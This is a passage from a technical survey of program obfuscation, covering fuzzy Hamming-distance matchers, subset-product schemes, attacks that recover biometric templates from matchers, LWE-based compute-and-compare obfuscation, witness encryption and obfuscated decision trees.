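For biometrics, Hamming-ball min-entropy is limited by the matcher's false match rate, the chance that it accepts a reading from the wrong person. An attacker who submits other people's readings needs on average one divided by that rate to get in, as Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, note for face recognition. The best possible guess is at least as likely to be accepted as a random person's reading, so a matcher with a false match rate of one in a million has at most 20 bits of Hamming-ball min-entropy, regardless of the length of its templates or the choice of obfuscator.

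### Publishing a correction along with a hash

Lynn and colleagues left the obfuscation of such proximity tests as an open problem in 2004. A random oracle doesn't obviously help, because the hashes of two nearby strings are unrelated. In *Correcting Errors Without Leaking Partial Information* (2005), Dodis and Smith solved the problem for secrets with enough entropy. Their program contains a hash of x and extra data that lets the user correct errors.

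The extra data come from an error-correcting code, a set of n-bit codewords so far apart that a decoder can still identify the right one after a few bits have changed. The obfuscator picks a random codeword c and publishes s = x ⊕ c. A user with input y computes y ⊕ s, which equals c except where y differs from x. If they differ in only a few bits, the decoder recovers c, and the user computes s ⊕ c to get x and checks it against the hash.

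For example, the code with the two codewords 000 and 111 corrects one error. For the secret 101 and the codeword 111, the obfuscator publishes s = 010. A user with 100 computes 100 ⊕ 010 = 110, decodes it to 111, and recovers 111 ⊕ 010 = 101.

The attacker also learns from the published s that the secret is either 010 or 101. In general, a code with 2^k codewords leaves 2^k candidates, so a uniformly random secret drops from n bits of entropy to k. This loss is largely unavoidable. If a code corrects 32 errors in 256 bits, the balls of radius 32 around its codewords cannot overlap, so it has at most 2^120 codewords. Codes with fast decoders have far fewer. The standard BCH codes of length 255 have at most 2^47 codewords if they must correct 32 errors. At ten billion hashes a second, an attacker could check all 2^47 candidates in about four hours.

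Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2006), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, use data like s, which they call a secure sketch, to derive cryptographic keys from biometrics. For that purpose, knowing how much entropy remains is often enough. An obfuscator must also hide every individual fact about x, and a fixed linear code does not. In the example, s always reveals whether the first two bits of the secret are equal. With a real biometric, a leaked combination of bits might relate to the person's age.

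Dodis and Smith therefore draw the code at random from a large family. They start with one good code over a larger alphabet, multiply each coordinate by a random non-zero number, and write the results in binary. The decoder works as well as before, but any particular combination of bits leaks for only a tiny fraction of the codes. If the min-entropy of x is a constant fraction of n, the code can correct a constant fraction of errors while the sketch gives even an attacker with unlimited computing power almost no help in predicting any function of x chosen in advance. The hash is also randomised and has the same kind of secrecy guarantee.

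The guarantee covers only a limited number of programs for the same secret. Each new program comes with a new code and reveals another n − k linear equations in the bits of x, until the equations determine x. (Compute-and-compare obfuscation, the subject of the next section, gives private sketches of another kind, based on LWE.)

### A product of small primes

Galbraith and Zobernig (2019), in *Obfuscated Fuzzy Hamming Distance and Conjunctions from Subset Product Problems*, replaced the code with ordinary arithmetic. Their obfuscator assigns a different small prime pᵢ to each position. It also chooses a larger prime q such that the product of any r of the small primes is less than q/2. It then multiplies the primes at the positions where x has a 1 and publishes

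X = p₁^x₁ · p₂^x₂ ⋯ pₙ^xₙ (mod q),

together with q and the list of primes.

To test y, the user computes the same kind of product Y and divides: E = X/Y modulo q. Wherever x and y agree, the prime cancels. Let N be the product of the primes where x has a 1 and y has a 0, and D the product where it is the other way round. Then E equals N/D modulo q, so for some whole number s

E·D = N + s·q, and therefore E/q − s/D = N/(q·D).

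If x and y differ in at most r places, N·D is less than q/2, so the right-hand side is less than 1/(2D²). By a classical theorem, any fraction this close to E/q is one of its convergents, the approximations obtained by truncating its continued fraction. Euclid's algorithm computes them all quickly. For each convergent, the user takes the denominator as a candidate for D, computes E·D modulo q as the candidate for N, and checks whether both are products of distinct primes from the list. If they are, those primes mark the positions where x and y differ.

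This example uses eight positions, the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and r = 2. The largest product of two of these primes is 323, so q = 719 is large enough. The secret 10010110 selects 2, 7, 13 and 17. Their product is 3,094, so X = 3,094 mod 719 = 218. A user enters 11010010, which gives Y = 2 · 3 · 7 · 17 = 714 and E = 244, because 244 · 714 mod 719 = 218. The convergents of 244/719 begin 0/1, 1/2, 1/3.

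| Candidate for D | E·D modulo 719 | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 244 | 2² · 61, not in the list |
| 2 | 488 | 2³ · 61, not in the list |
| 3 | 13 | 13, in the list |

So D = 3 and N = 13. The errors are at the second and sixth positions, and flipping those bits of the input gives the secret.

An input far from x can occasionally produce an E that also factors in this way. The program therefore includes an obfuscated point function for x, such as a hash, and checks the decoded string against it. *Mathematical Aspects of Program Obfuscation* (Zobernig, 2020) gives a heuristic argument about lattices which suggests that such false accepts disappear when r is large enough (above 134 for 512-bit strings), making the check unnecessary.

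Zobernig timed the scheme with 511-bit strings and up to 85 errors. Obfuscation took 52 milliseconds on a desktop computer, a test took 14 milliseconds, and the data for the product test fit in a kilobyte. For comparison, Zobernig cites a lattice-based program that took up 213 gigabytes for 24-bit strings and a threshold of three errors. An attacker could find a string that program accepts with about 7,200 guesses.

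### The modular subset product problem

Recovering x from the primes, q and X is what Galbraith and Zobernig call the modular subset product problem. Its decision version is to determine whether X comes from a secret string or is a random number modulo q. If the decision version is hard for a distribution of secrets with enough Hamming-ball min-entropy, and the point function stays secure when the attacker also sees X, the obfuscator satisfies average-case VBB. If the search version is hard and there are no false accepts, the obfuscator is input-hiding, because anyone who finds an accepted input can decode it to x.

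This is a different kind of security from that of Dodis and Smith's sketch. For n = 256 and r = 32, q has about 335 bits, so X is longer than the secret and normally determines it completely. An attacker with unlimited computing power could recover x, so security depends on the problem being computationally hard.

A simple attack splits the string in half, tabulates the products for one half, and looks for matches with the other, which takes about 2^(n/2) steps. Galbraith and Zobernig conjecture that no attack on the decision version is substantially faster than the faster of two methods, this one and guessing an accepted input. For n = 256 and r = 32, the fastest attack would then take about 2^120 steps.

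The conjecture looks too optimistic. An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms modulo q can turn the product into a sum,

log X = x₁ log p₁ + … + xₙ log pₙ (mod q − 1),

and Zobernig cites an algorithm that solves such subset-sum problems in about 2^(0.291n) steps. For n = 256 that is 2^74, although the algorithm also needs some 2^66 units of memory. The logarithms are no obstacle at this size, since Fabrice Boudot and colleagues computed discrete logarithms modulo a 795-bit prime in 2019. The table compares this attack with guessing for uniformly random secrets.

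| n | r | Guesses needed | Size of q | Subset-sum steps, given the logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 2^120 | 335 bits | 2^74 |
| 512 | 32 | 2^343 | 372 bits | 2^149 |
| 512 | 128 | 2^101 | 1,490 bits | 2^149 |
| 1,024 | 306 | 2^127 | 3,915 bits | 2^298 |

With 512 bits or more, the scheme comfortably withstands both attacks. In the last two rows, guessing takes less computation than the other attack, so the number of tolerated errors limits the security.

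Galbraith and Zobernig also prove that, for part of the range, the problem is as hard as computing discrete logarithms. The proof applies when q is smaller than 2^n, so that almost every number modulo q is a product of some subset of the primes. Suppose someone has a program that finds these subsets. She picks a random exponent a, computes g^a, and uses the program to write it as a product of the small primes. Each answer gives a linear equation in the primes' unknown logarithms. With n independent equations, she can solve for all these logarithms, and she can then find the logarithm of any other number with one more call to the program.

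The proof covers up to 44 errors in 512 bits, which includes the second row of the table. For that row, however, it shows only that the problem is at least as hard as computing discrete logarithms modulo a 372-bit prime q, which is feasible. A 2,048-bit q would require a secret of about 2,048 bits, with at most 147 errors. The proof also gives no assurance against quantum computers, which could compute the logarithms for any q. Zobernig conjectures that the problem resists quantum attacks in the same range, because the resulting sums are too dense for the known lattice shortcuts. The assumption is still new and needs more study before anyone relies on it.

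The obfuscated program always reveals whether x has an even or odd number of 1s at the positions whose primes are not squares modulo q, because anyone can check whether X is a square modulo q. Galbraith and Zobernig choose q so that (q − 1)/2 is also prime, which prevents similar leaks from other small factors of q − 1. Leaking this one bit doesn't violate VBB, since the primes are random and nobody can predict which parity will leak. But slightly more than 256 programs for the same 256-bit string, each with fresh primes, would reveal x, just as repeated copies broke Canetti and Dakdouk's modified point function.

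### The same scheme for wildcards

A small change turns the program into a conjunction obfuscator. The owner raises each prime to the power 1 for a fixed 1, −1 for a fixed 0, and 0 for a wildcard. With the primes 2, 3 and 5, the pattern 1★0 becomes X = 2/5. The input 110 becomes Y = 2 · 3/5, so X/Y = 1/3, where the leftover 3 marks the wildcard. The input 010, whose first bit is wrong, gives Y = 3/(2 · 5) and X/Y = 2²/3. The decoder can tell a wrong bit from a wildcard because a wrong bit always leaves the square of a prime, while a wildcard leaves a single prime.

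This works only when fewer than half of the positions are wildcards. A pattern with 1,000 positions and 900 wildcards can still be evasive, and the group-based schemes of the previous section can handle it, but this scheme cannot. An attacker, unlike an honest user, can also leave a prime out of Y wherever he suspects a wildcard, so the pattern must be hard to approximate even with strings of 0s, 1s and wildcards. Galbraith and Li (2020) later proposed another conjunction obfuscator, based on a variant they call the twin subset product problem.

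### One accepted input reveals the secret

Anyone who enters an accepted string into Galbraith and Zobernig's program learns the exact secret, because the decoder finds every error. The code-based program has the same property. Someone with only black-box access can also recover the secret from an accepted string, so this is not a flaw in either construction.

Suppose the box accepts y. The attacker flips the first bit of y, then also the second, and so on, until the box rejects. Each flip changes the distance to x by one, so the last accepted string z is at distance exactly r. The attacker then flips each bit of z separately, undoing each flip before the next. If z agrees with x at that position, the distance grows to r + 1 and the box rejects. If they differ, the distance shrinks and the box accepts. After n of these queries, the attacker knows every bit of x.

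The first stage needs at most 2r queries, because 2r + 1 flips always take the string out of the ball. Durbet and colleagues give the same total for a similar earlier attack, n + 2r, which is 320 queries for n = 256 and r = 32. In the eight-bit example, the input 11010010 is already at distance 2 from the secret. Flipping any single bit other than the second or sixth makes the box reject.

VBB therefore allows the obfuscated program to reveal x to anyone with an accepted input, just as it lets a conjunction reveal its wildcards.

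### What this means for a deployed matcher

Anyone a password checker accepts already has the password, but a fuzzy matcher reveals the enrolled template to everyone it accepts, including strangers who match by accident. With a false match rate of one in a million, about ten people in a population of ten million would match a given template by accident. If the template is a fingerprint, its owner can't change it after a leak the way they could change a password.

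An attacker who holds the program can also search for a match offline. At Zobernig's 14 milliseconds per test, testing a million readings from other people takes less than four hours. Malware on the owner's device can read x from memory during a genuine login, when the decoder reconstructs it.

Keeping the template encrypted on a server that answers only yes or no does little to protect it. Rahimi and colleagues attack face-recognition systems of this type, which compare lists of numbers computed by a neural network. In one common design, the accepted lists fill a sphere around the template. Starting from one accepted list, the attacker moves outwards in a random direction and finds the sphere's boundary by repeatedly halving the interval. In d dimensions, d + 1 such boundary points determine the sphere, and its centre is the template. With 512 numbers per face and 20 halvings per point,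 the attack takes 10,260 queries after the first acceptance. Rahimi and colleagues cut the number of queries by more than 80 per cent with a generative model of faces.

Unlike a published program, a server can lock an account after a few failed attempts. A matcher must also not reveal how close a failed attempt was. Durbet and colleagues show that if a matcher returns the distance for every input, an attacker can recover the secret without finding an accepted input. For a 256-bit string, 257 queries are enough, since flipping any input bit raises or lowers the distance.

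If both parties can be online, they can compare their data without handing over a program. Blass and Noubir's *Assumption-Free Fuzzy PSI via Predicate Encryption* describes a protocol for finding all pairs of strings, one from each party's set, within a given Hamming distance of each other. Each comparison needs the other party's cooperation, so that party can limit how many guesses an attacker gets.

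## Comparing the result of any computation with a hidden value: compute-and-compare programs

Each obfuscator so far handles one kind of test. In 2017 two teams independently found a method that handles almost all of these tests and many more. Wichs and Zirdelis, and Goyal, Koppula and Waters, in *Lockable Obfuscation*, obfuscate programs that run some computation f on the input and accept if the result equals a hidden target y:

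CC[f, y](x) = 1 if f(x) = y, and 0 otherwise.

The function f can be any efficiently computable function, such as a decoder, a decryption algorithm or a neural network (discussed in a later section). Another version outputs a message z instead of a 1, so y works like the password of a digital locker. The two constructions are essentially the same, and both are secure under LWE.

### What stays hidden, and on what condition

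Both teams prove security with a simulator that cannot query the program. Given only the size of f and the lengths of the input, the target and the message, the simulator must produce a fake program that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real one. The real program therefore hides f, y and z, and even what kind of test it performs.

This guarantee implies average-case VBB. Suppose an attacker tries to guess a yes/no fact about the real program. Wichs and Zirdelis add that fact to the auxiliary input, which lowers y's entropy by at most one bit, so the fake remains indistinguishable from the real program. If the attacker guessed correctly more often from the real program than from the fake, anyone who knew the fact could use the attacker to tell the two apart. The attacker therefore guesses equally well from the fake, which contains no information about f, y or z.

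The guarantee holds if y has at least λ^ε bits of pseudo-entropy given f, z and the auxiliary input, where λ is the security parameter and ε is any positive constant. Goyal and colleagues require y to be uniformly random and independent of f and z, but a suitable pseudorandom generator extends their result to the pseudo-entropy condition.

The condition restricts only y, which must be unpredictable whether f is public or secret. If f is a spam filter with two possible verdicts, y has at most one bit of entropy and the theorem does not apply. When the condition holds, the program is evasive, because running it on a fixed input x tests only one guess, f(x), for the value of y. Not all evasive programs have this form, and a later section discusses some that cannot be obfuscated.

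The value y must also stay unpredictable given z. The program T from the section on point functions, which defeats every locker if iO exists, shows why. T runs other programs on the password x, so someone who knows the locker's message m can submit programs that output m only if a chosen bit of their input is 1, and thus read x one bit at a time. The password is therefore not hidden from someone who has both T and m, and the 2017 theorems do not cover this case.

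### Encodings that lead from one matrix to another

The construction uses graph-induced encodings, which Craig Gentry, Sergey Gorbunov and Shai Halevi introduced in 2015. The lattice scheme for conjunctions used a version with polynomials. Here, A and A′ are matrices with n rows and m columns, whose entries are integers modulo q. An encoding of a small secret matrix S from A to A′ is a small matrix C with

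A·C = S·A′ + E,

where E is a matrix of small errors, or A·C ≈ S·A′ for short. As in the conjunction scheme, finding C takes secret information, a trapdoor that the obfuscator generates together with A.

Multiplying encodings chains them. If D leads from A′ to A″ and hides T, then A·C·D ≈ S·T·A″, with larger errors.

A single encoding can also connect several pairs of matrices. The obfuscator stacks A₀ on top of A₁, generates one trapdoor for the stack, and finds a single small C such that

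A₀·C ≈ S·B₁ and A₁·C ≈ S·B₀.

This C swaps two states, taking a user from A₀ to B₁ or from A₁ to B₀. Another encoding might leave the state unchanged by connecting A₀ to B₀ and A₁ to B₁. The security proof shows that users cannot tell these two kinds of encoding apart.

### A program with two steps

A branching program reads one input bit per step and moves between a small number of states. In the type used here, each value of the bit permutes the states in a fixed way. The program starts in state 0, and its final state is its output.

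Suppose f takes two bits and returns (x₁ XOR x₂, x₂), and the target is 10. Only the input 10 gives this result. The obfuscator needs one branching program for each output bit. The program for the first bit swaps states 0 and 1 whenever it reads a 1. The program for the second bit does nothing in its first step and swaps the states in its second step if x₂ is 1.

For the XOR program, the obfuscator chooses matrices A₀ and A₁ for the initial states, B₀ and B₁ for the states after one step, and F₀ and F₁ for the final states. It also picks small random secrets, S₀ and S₁ for the two values of the first bit and T₀ and T₁ for the two values of the second. The encodings C₀ and C₁ hide S₀ and S₁, and D₀ and D₁ hide T₀ and T₁. On input 10, the user computes

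A₀·C₁·D₀ ≈ S₁·B₁·D₀ ≈ S₁·T₀·F₁.

The copy program has its own matrices, marked with a prime, and its own encodings, which hide the same four secrets. On input 10, its result is close to S₁·T₀·F₀′. The user adds the two programs' results and gets approximately S₁·T₀·(F₁ + F₀′). To make 10 the target, the obfuscator chooses F₁ at random and sets F₀′ = −F₁.

| Input | f(x) | Sum, apart from small errors |
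|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | S₀·T₀·(F₀ + F₀′) |
| 01 | 11 | S₀·T₁·(F₁ + F₁′) |
| 10 | 10 | S₁·T₀·(F₁ + F₀′) = 0 |
| 11 | 01 | S₁·T₁·(F₀ + F₁′) |

On input 10, only the small errors remain, so the program accepts. On every other input, the bracket contains a random matrix, and multiplying it by invertible secrets leaves it random. Its entries are spread over the whole range modulo q, so the program rejects. The cancellation works only because both branching programs use the same secrets. The published code consists of A₀, A₀′ and the eight encodings.

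Longer targets work the same way. The obfuscator draws all the final matrices at random except one, which it sets so that the matrices selected by the bits of y add up to zero. To release a one-bit message, Goyal and colleagues make the sum zero for the message 0 and a matrix with √q on its diagonal for the message 1, which users can recognise despite the errors. For longer messages, Wichs and Zirdelis use one program per bit, much as Canetti and Dakdouk did in their locker.

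### Replacing the program with random matrices

The proof starts from the final matrices and works backwards. These matrices are unusual only in that the ones selected by y add up to zero. The obfuscator calculates one of them from the others, so that matrix is a hash of y. It has n·m entries of log q bits each. As long as y has slightly more than n·m·log q bits of entropy, the hash looks uniformly random even to someone who knows f and all the other matrices.

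In the next stage of the proof, all the final matrices are random. An encoding for the last step is a small solution C of A·C = S·F + E. Because F is random, LWE implies that S·F + E looks like a random matrix. The trapdoor method guarantees that a small solution for a random right-hand side looks like a small random matrix drawn independently of A. The proof can therefore replace the last step's encodings with small random matrices that don't depend on how the states moved.

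The matrices just before the last step then no longer need their trapdoor, so they too can be purely random. The same argument removes the encodings of the step before, and so on back to the start. Only random matrices of the right sizes remain, which is what the simulator produces.

The number of replacements grows with the length of the branching program, not with the number of possible inputs. As Goyal and colleagues point out, many proofs for iO and related schemes go through the inputs one by one, so they must assume that LWE is hard even for attackers with far more than polynomial time. This proof assumes only that LWE is hard for polynomial-time attackers. However, the growing errors force a large modulus, as they did for conjunctions, so the construction needs LWE to be hard when the ratio of the modulus to the noise is almost exponential in n. Cryptographers believe LWE is hard at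 this ratio, but most lattice-based encryption relies on a much smaller one.

### Why other uses of these encodings failed

Gentry, Gorbunov and Halevi proposed their encodings for general obfuscation and for key agreement among several parties, but did not prove either use secure. Other cryptographers broke the key agreement scheme in 2016. Brakerski and colleagues found that the encodings have provable properties when they form a single chain, and used this to obfuscate conjunctions.

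The original obfuscation proposal encoded the program's transition matrices as secrets, but LWE does not protect secrets with so much structure. The 2017 construction instead encodes random masks that are independent of the program. The program determines only which matrices each encoding connects, and the proof removes that information one step at a time.

The attacks on multilinear maps typically relied on successful zero tests. Here a small sum appears only when f(x) = y. An attacker who knew f and found such an x could compute y, which contradicts the assumption that y is unpredictable. The owner of y can see small sums, but the scheme does not need to hide y from its owner.

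### From branching programs to all circuits

David Barrington proved that any circuit of depth d can be converted into a branching program with five states and at most 4^d steps. Making all the programs read the input bits in the same fixed order multiplies the number of steps by at most the number of input bits. Before that adjustment, the upper bound is about a million steps for a circuit of depth 10 and about 10^30 for one of depth 50, so the method directly handles only shallow circuits.

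Both teams get around this limit with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The obfuscator encrypts a description of f, publishes the ciphertext, and obfuscates only a small program that tests whether a given ciphertext decrypts to y. To evaluate the obfuscated program on x, a user computes an encryption of f(x) from the published ciphertext and runs the tester on it. Decryption is a shallow computation, so the tester can be written as a branching program whose length is manageable in theory, however complicated f is.

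The tester contains the decryption key, so the proof must replace the tester before it can rely on the encryption's security. Since y is unpredictable even to someone who knows the key, the simulator can substitute a fake tester that contains no key. The published code then depends on the key only through ordinary ciphertexts, which hide f.

With encryption that supports circuits up to a chosen depth, LWE is the only assumption. Encryption without a depth limit also requires circular security, the assumption that the scheme stays secure when it encrypts its own secret key. The obfuscated program can then be much shorter than the computation it performs. For two programs with equally long descriptions, the obfuscation of one that runs for a trillion steps is only slightly larger than that of one that runs for a thousand.

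### Reducing the entropy demand

The basic construction needs an extremely long target y. With n = 4,000 and a 100-bit modulus, which is roughly enough for two steps, the formulas of Wichs and Zirdelis give m = 2,000,000, ignoring constant factors. The target would then need 800 billion bits (100 gigabytes) of pseudo-entropy, and longer programs need even more.

The solution is to stretch y with a pseudorandom generator G. The obfuscator then hides a program that compares G(f(x)) with G(y). If G never maps two different values to the same output, this program accepts the same inputs as the original. When y is short and unpredictable, G(y) looks fully random, so it has as much pseudo-entropy as the proof requires.

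If a longer G(y) required a longer branching program, the modulus would have to grow, and a larger modulus would require an even longer G(y). Both teams avoid this circularity by using a generator whose output bits can each be computed by a short branching program. The length of these programs does not depend on the number of output bits. One such generator, based on LWE, multiplies the seed by a public random matrix and rounds the result.

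Goyal and colleagues explain why their proof would not work without the generator. The tester's input is an encryption of f(x), so it is longer than the target. The errors grow as the branching programs read this input, so the modulus q must have more bits than the input. The target would therefore have fewer than log q bits, but the proof requires it to have more than n·m·log q bits.

The requirement of λ^ε bits is asymptotic, and Wichs and Zirdelis warn that the actual security level falls as ε approaches zero. They also cover computationally unpredictable targets, which are infeasible to compute but may have no pseudo-entropy. This case requires a generator that works with such targets as seeds, which exists in the random oracle model or if DDH is exponentially hard in elliptic-curve groups. *Hidden Cosets and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* gives an intermediate result under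 LWE and iO, for targets that an efficient attacker can guess only with sub-exponentially small probability.

### Earlier tests as special cases

Many of the tests in the previous sections fit this form with a suitable choice of f.

| Test | f(x) | Target y |
|---|---|---|
| Password | x itself | the password |
| Pattern 1★0 | the first and third bits of x | 10 |
| System of linear equations | M·x, for a secret matrix M | the right-hand sides |
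| Approximate match | a hash of x after error correction | the same hash of the stored string |

Wichs and Zirdelis call the programs in the third row affine testers. They are secure if the right-hand sides have enough pseudo-entropy given M, even if M is public. A hyperplane through the origin always has a right-hand side of zero, so its test a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ = 0 must be rewritten to meet this condition. When x₃ is not zero, the program can compute (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂)/x₃ and compare the result with −a₃, which is unpredictable if the owner drew a₃ at random from a large field.

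For conjunctions, the general method relies on a more standard assumption than entropic Ring-LWE and also hides that the program is a conjunction. Unlike the group-based constructions, it is not vulnerable to Shor's algorithm. *A Note on Copy-Protection from Random Oracles* (2022) points out that both 2017 schemes are secure against quantum attackers if LWE is. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation of Null Quantum Circuits and Applications* (2021) extends the method to quantum programs that almost always give the same output on the same input.

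The special-purpose schemes still have some theoretical advantages. The compute-and-compare theorem is average-case and requires λ^ε bits of entropy, whereas Canetti's pair protects passwords with only slightly more than logarithmic min-entropy, and Canetti and colleagues proved worst-case VBB for hyperplanes in a fixed number of dimensions.

The size of the obfuscated program is a far greater drawback in practice. In the construction of Goyal and colleagues, the number of steps is the length of the encrypted f(x) times 4^d, where d is the combined depth of decryption, hashing and the generator. If d is only 10, which is optimistic, and the encrypted result has 100,000 bits, the program has about 100 billion steps. If each step adds 40 bits to the modulus, as in the two-step calculation above, a single number modulo q takes up half a terabyte, and the program contains huge matrices of numbers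 that size or slightly smaller. Better encodings could reduce this enormously, as they did for Cousins and colleagues' conjunctions, but there seems to be no published implementation of the general construction.

### Sketches that reveal nothing

A secure sketch is the error-correcting data used for approximate matching. Dodis and Smith needed specially randomised codes to stop a sketch from leaking individual facts about the secret, but Wichs and Zirdelis can make any secure sketch private without changing its code.

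Their program contains the ordinary sketch σ of a secret w. It uses σ to correct the user's reading, hashes the result and compares this hash with that of w. If the hashes match, the program releases σ, which the user applies to the reading to recover w. Anyone without a close enough reading learns nothing about w, provided the hash looks random to someone who knows σ. The hash must therefore be somewhat shorter than the entropy w has left once σ is known.

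Hiding σ does not make the secret harder to guess in practice. With the BCH codes discussed earlier, the hash must have fewer than 47 bits, and an attacker can try 2^47 candidates. The private sketch prevents leaks of individual facts, but only when enough entropy remains for the hash.

### Testing encrypted data

The tester inside the general construction, which Wichs and Zirdelis call a plaintext equality tester, is useful on its own. The owner of an encryption key can publish a program that takes any ciphertext and reports whether it decrypts to a hidden value y, or whether some function of the decrypted message equals y. Publishing this program does not weaken the encryption if y has enough pseudo-entropy given the key and that function, because the simulator can produce a fake tester without the key.

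With homomorphic encryption, anyone can compute on the owner's encrypted data and then check whether the result is y. The theorem does not provide a test for a known value such as zero, because a known value has no entropy. Such a test would be far more powerful. According to Wichs and Zirdelis, adding a secure zero test to fully homomorphic encryption is essentially equivalent to building multilinear maps.

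The tester can also be used to show that, under LWE, circular security is an extra assumption, because a scheme can be secure for ordinary messages and fail completely when it encrypts its own key. The counterexample starts with a secure scheme that encrypts one bit at a time. It adds a random y to the secret key and publishes a tester that releases the decryption key when given an encryption of y. Ordinary messages remain safe because only the key's owner knows y. But if the owner encrypts the secret key bit by bit, the ciphertexts include an encryption of y, which an attacker can give to the tester to get the decryption key.

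Both teams also use this kind of program to hide the attributes in attribute-based encryption. In such a scheme, a ciphertext carries attributes, such as the sender and subject of an email, and each decryption key works only for certain attributes. The attributes may be visible to everyone. To hide them, the sender encrypts a random y under the attributes, then publishes an obfuscated program that tries to decrypt y with the user's key and releases the real message if it succeeds. Users whose keys do not fit learn neither the message nor the attributes.

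### Hiding which useless program one holds

The same idea turns witness encryption into a weak form of obfuscation. Witness encryption encrypts a message under a mathematical statement instead of a key, such as the statement that a circuit C accepts some input. Anyone who knows such an input can decrypt the message. If no such input exists, the ciphertext hides the message from every efficient attacker.

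To obfuscate C, Wichs and Zirdelis choose a random y and encrypt it under the statement that C accepts some input. They then obfuscate a program that tries to decrypt this ciphertext with its input x and compares the result with y. If C accepts x, decryption yields y and the program accepts. Otherwise the program rejects, as C does.

Suppose C rejects every input. The statement is then false, so the ciphertext hides y, and y has full pseudo-entropy given everything in the program. By the compute-and-compare theorem, the obfuscated program is indistinguishable from a simulated one generated from its size alone. Two circuits of the same size that always reject therefore have indistinguishable obfuscations. Cryptographers call this null obfuscation. Null obfuscation also implies witness encryption, so under LWE each can be built from the other.

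Null obfuscation is a useful component of other cryptographic schemes, even though a program that always rejects is useless to run. It does not protect evasive programs in general. For instance, a software patch blocks a bad input that exists, so the statement "this circuit accepts some input" is true, and witness encryption gives no security guarantee even if nobody can find the input. Wichs and Zirdelis left open whether null obfuscation implies full iO.

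### Witness encryption from an ordinary group

Until recently, the only way to build witness encryption from standard assumptions was through iO, which itself gives null obfuscation. Some more direct proposals have done poorly, and cryptographers broke two related candidates in 2026. In September 2026, *Witness Encryption via Prime-Order Generic Groups* by Hair and Sahai gave a construction that needs only an ordinary group and proved it secure in the generic group model without any unproved hardness assumption. Hair and Sahai suggested a general strategy, and the AI model ChatGPT 6 Astra Ultra supplied all the major proof ideas and a draft of the paper.

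The method converts the statement into a list of square matrices M₁, …, M_k modulo a large prime p. If the statement is true, a witness gives a combination of these matrices that has rank one and equals u·vᵀ, where v contains only zeros and ones. If the statement is false, every non-zero combination has high rank.

To encrypt the bit 0, the sender picks a random vector s and a vector r of whole numbers between 1 and m, where m is the number of rows. The ciphertext contains two lists, g raised to each coordinate of s and g raised to each number sᵀ·M_j·r. To encrypt the bit 1, the sender replaces the second list with random group elements. Someone with a witness can combine the first list into h = g^(s·u). For the bit 0, the second list combines into h^(v·r). Since v·r is between 1 and m², the witness holder can find it by trying every value. For the bit 1, this search almost certainly fails.

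Without a witness, an attacker in the generic group model can only test linear relations among the hidden exponents. If the statement is false and every non-zero combination has rank at least R, each test that could distinguish the two bits succeeds with probability at most about m^(−R). For any constant c and sufficiently large statement size n, Hair and Sahai can make R large enough that an attacker who makes n^((log n)^c) group operations has an advantage of at most n^(−(log n)^c).

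This theorem does not give null obfuscation in the same model. The compute-and-compare program must contain the decryption algorithm as an ordinary circuit, but in the generic group model, decryption calls an external black box for every group operation. Hair and Sahai therefore assume that the witness encryption remains secure when built on some concrete group, and that LWE with a large modulus is hard. These assumptions give null obfuscation and several applications, including broadcast encryption that can identify users who leak their keys.

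The result covers only classical attackers, since Shor's algorithm would recover the hidden exponents in any known group of this kind. The construction is also far too large to use. For a statement of size 1,000, the paper's formulas give matrices with more than 10^30 rows, and the prime p needs at least as many bits as the matrices have rows.

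## Decision trees, and classifiers that accept only encrypted inputs

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of threshold tests, such as whether a patient's temperature is at most 38 degrees. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the input's class. Machine-learning software builds such trees from records of past cases. The owner of a tree may want to hide it because it can reveal details of those records.

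Banerjee, Galbraith and Russello (2023), in *Obfuscating Evasive Decision Trees*, use only hash functions to hide decision trees that accept or reject an input. Banerjee (2024), in *Designing Lightweight Cryptographic Primitives for Securing Industrial Control Systems*, describes the scheme in detail and motivates it with a medical example. A clinic trains a tree to diagnose a disease and wants patients to use it without seeing the tree or revealing their data. In interactive protocols, the clinic and patients exchange encrypted messages, and the three protocols in Banerjee's comparison need one, nine and at least six rounds. An obfuscated tree needs no rounds because patients can run it on their own computers.

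### Turning a path into hashes

A path from the root to an accepting leaf is a list of comparisons that must all hold. Comparisons on the same feature combine into an interval, so the path accepts a box of inputs (a rectangle when there are two features).

A hash can hide an equality test, but it cannot directly hide an interval, because the hashes of neighbouring numbers are unrelated. Banerjee and colleagues therefore split each interval into blocks of numbers that share a binary prefix, so that testing whether a number is in a block only requires checking its prefix for equality. For 4-bit numbers, the interval from 0 to 5 splits into 0–3, which all begin with 00, and 4–5, which both begin with 010. An interval of ℓ-bit numbers needs at most 2ℓ − 2 blocks.

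Take a tree of depth two with two 4-bit features. The root asks whether x₁ ≤ 5 and rejects if not. The next node asks whether x₂ ≤ 10 and accepts if not. The accepting path requires x₁ to be between 0 and 5, which gives the prefixes 00 and 010, and x₂ to be between 11 and 15, which gives 1011 and 11. The obfuscator hashes each prefix with a function H. It then joins the hashes for x₁ and x₂ in every combination and hashes each joined string with a second function H′:

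H′(H(00), H(1011)), H′(H(00), H(11)), H′(H(010), H(1011)), H′(H(010), H(11))

The published program contains these four values. A user with the input (5, 13), or 0101 and 1101 in binary, hashes every prefix of both numbers and tries all 16 combinations. The combination of 010 and 11 matches one of the four values, so the program accepts. For the input (6, 13), none of the first number's prefixes (0110, 011, 01 and 0) belongs to the interval, so the program rejects. The full scheme also has a marker for features that a path does not test, which raises the number of combinations to 25.

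The second hash forces an attacker to guess both features at once. If the obfuscator published H(00) and H(010) on their own, anyone could recover the prefixes 00 and 010 by hashing all 30 possible prefixes of a 4-bit number.

The obfuscator then pads the list with random strings so that its length does not reveal the number of blocks or accepting paths. For n features and depth d, the padded list has 2^d · (2ℓ − 2)^n entries, or 144 in this example.

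A dishonest obfuscator could hide a back door in the padding by replacing a random string with the hash of a combination that the program should reject. Banerjee constructs undetectable malicious obfuscators for two of the conjunction schemes described earlier. The proposed defence is for someone who knows the original program to repeat the obfuscation steps and check the result, which Banerjee acknowledges is inefficient.

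### The accepted box has to be hard to hit

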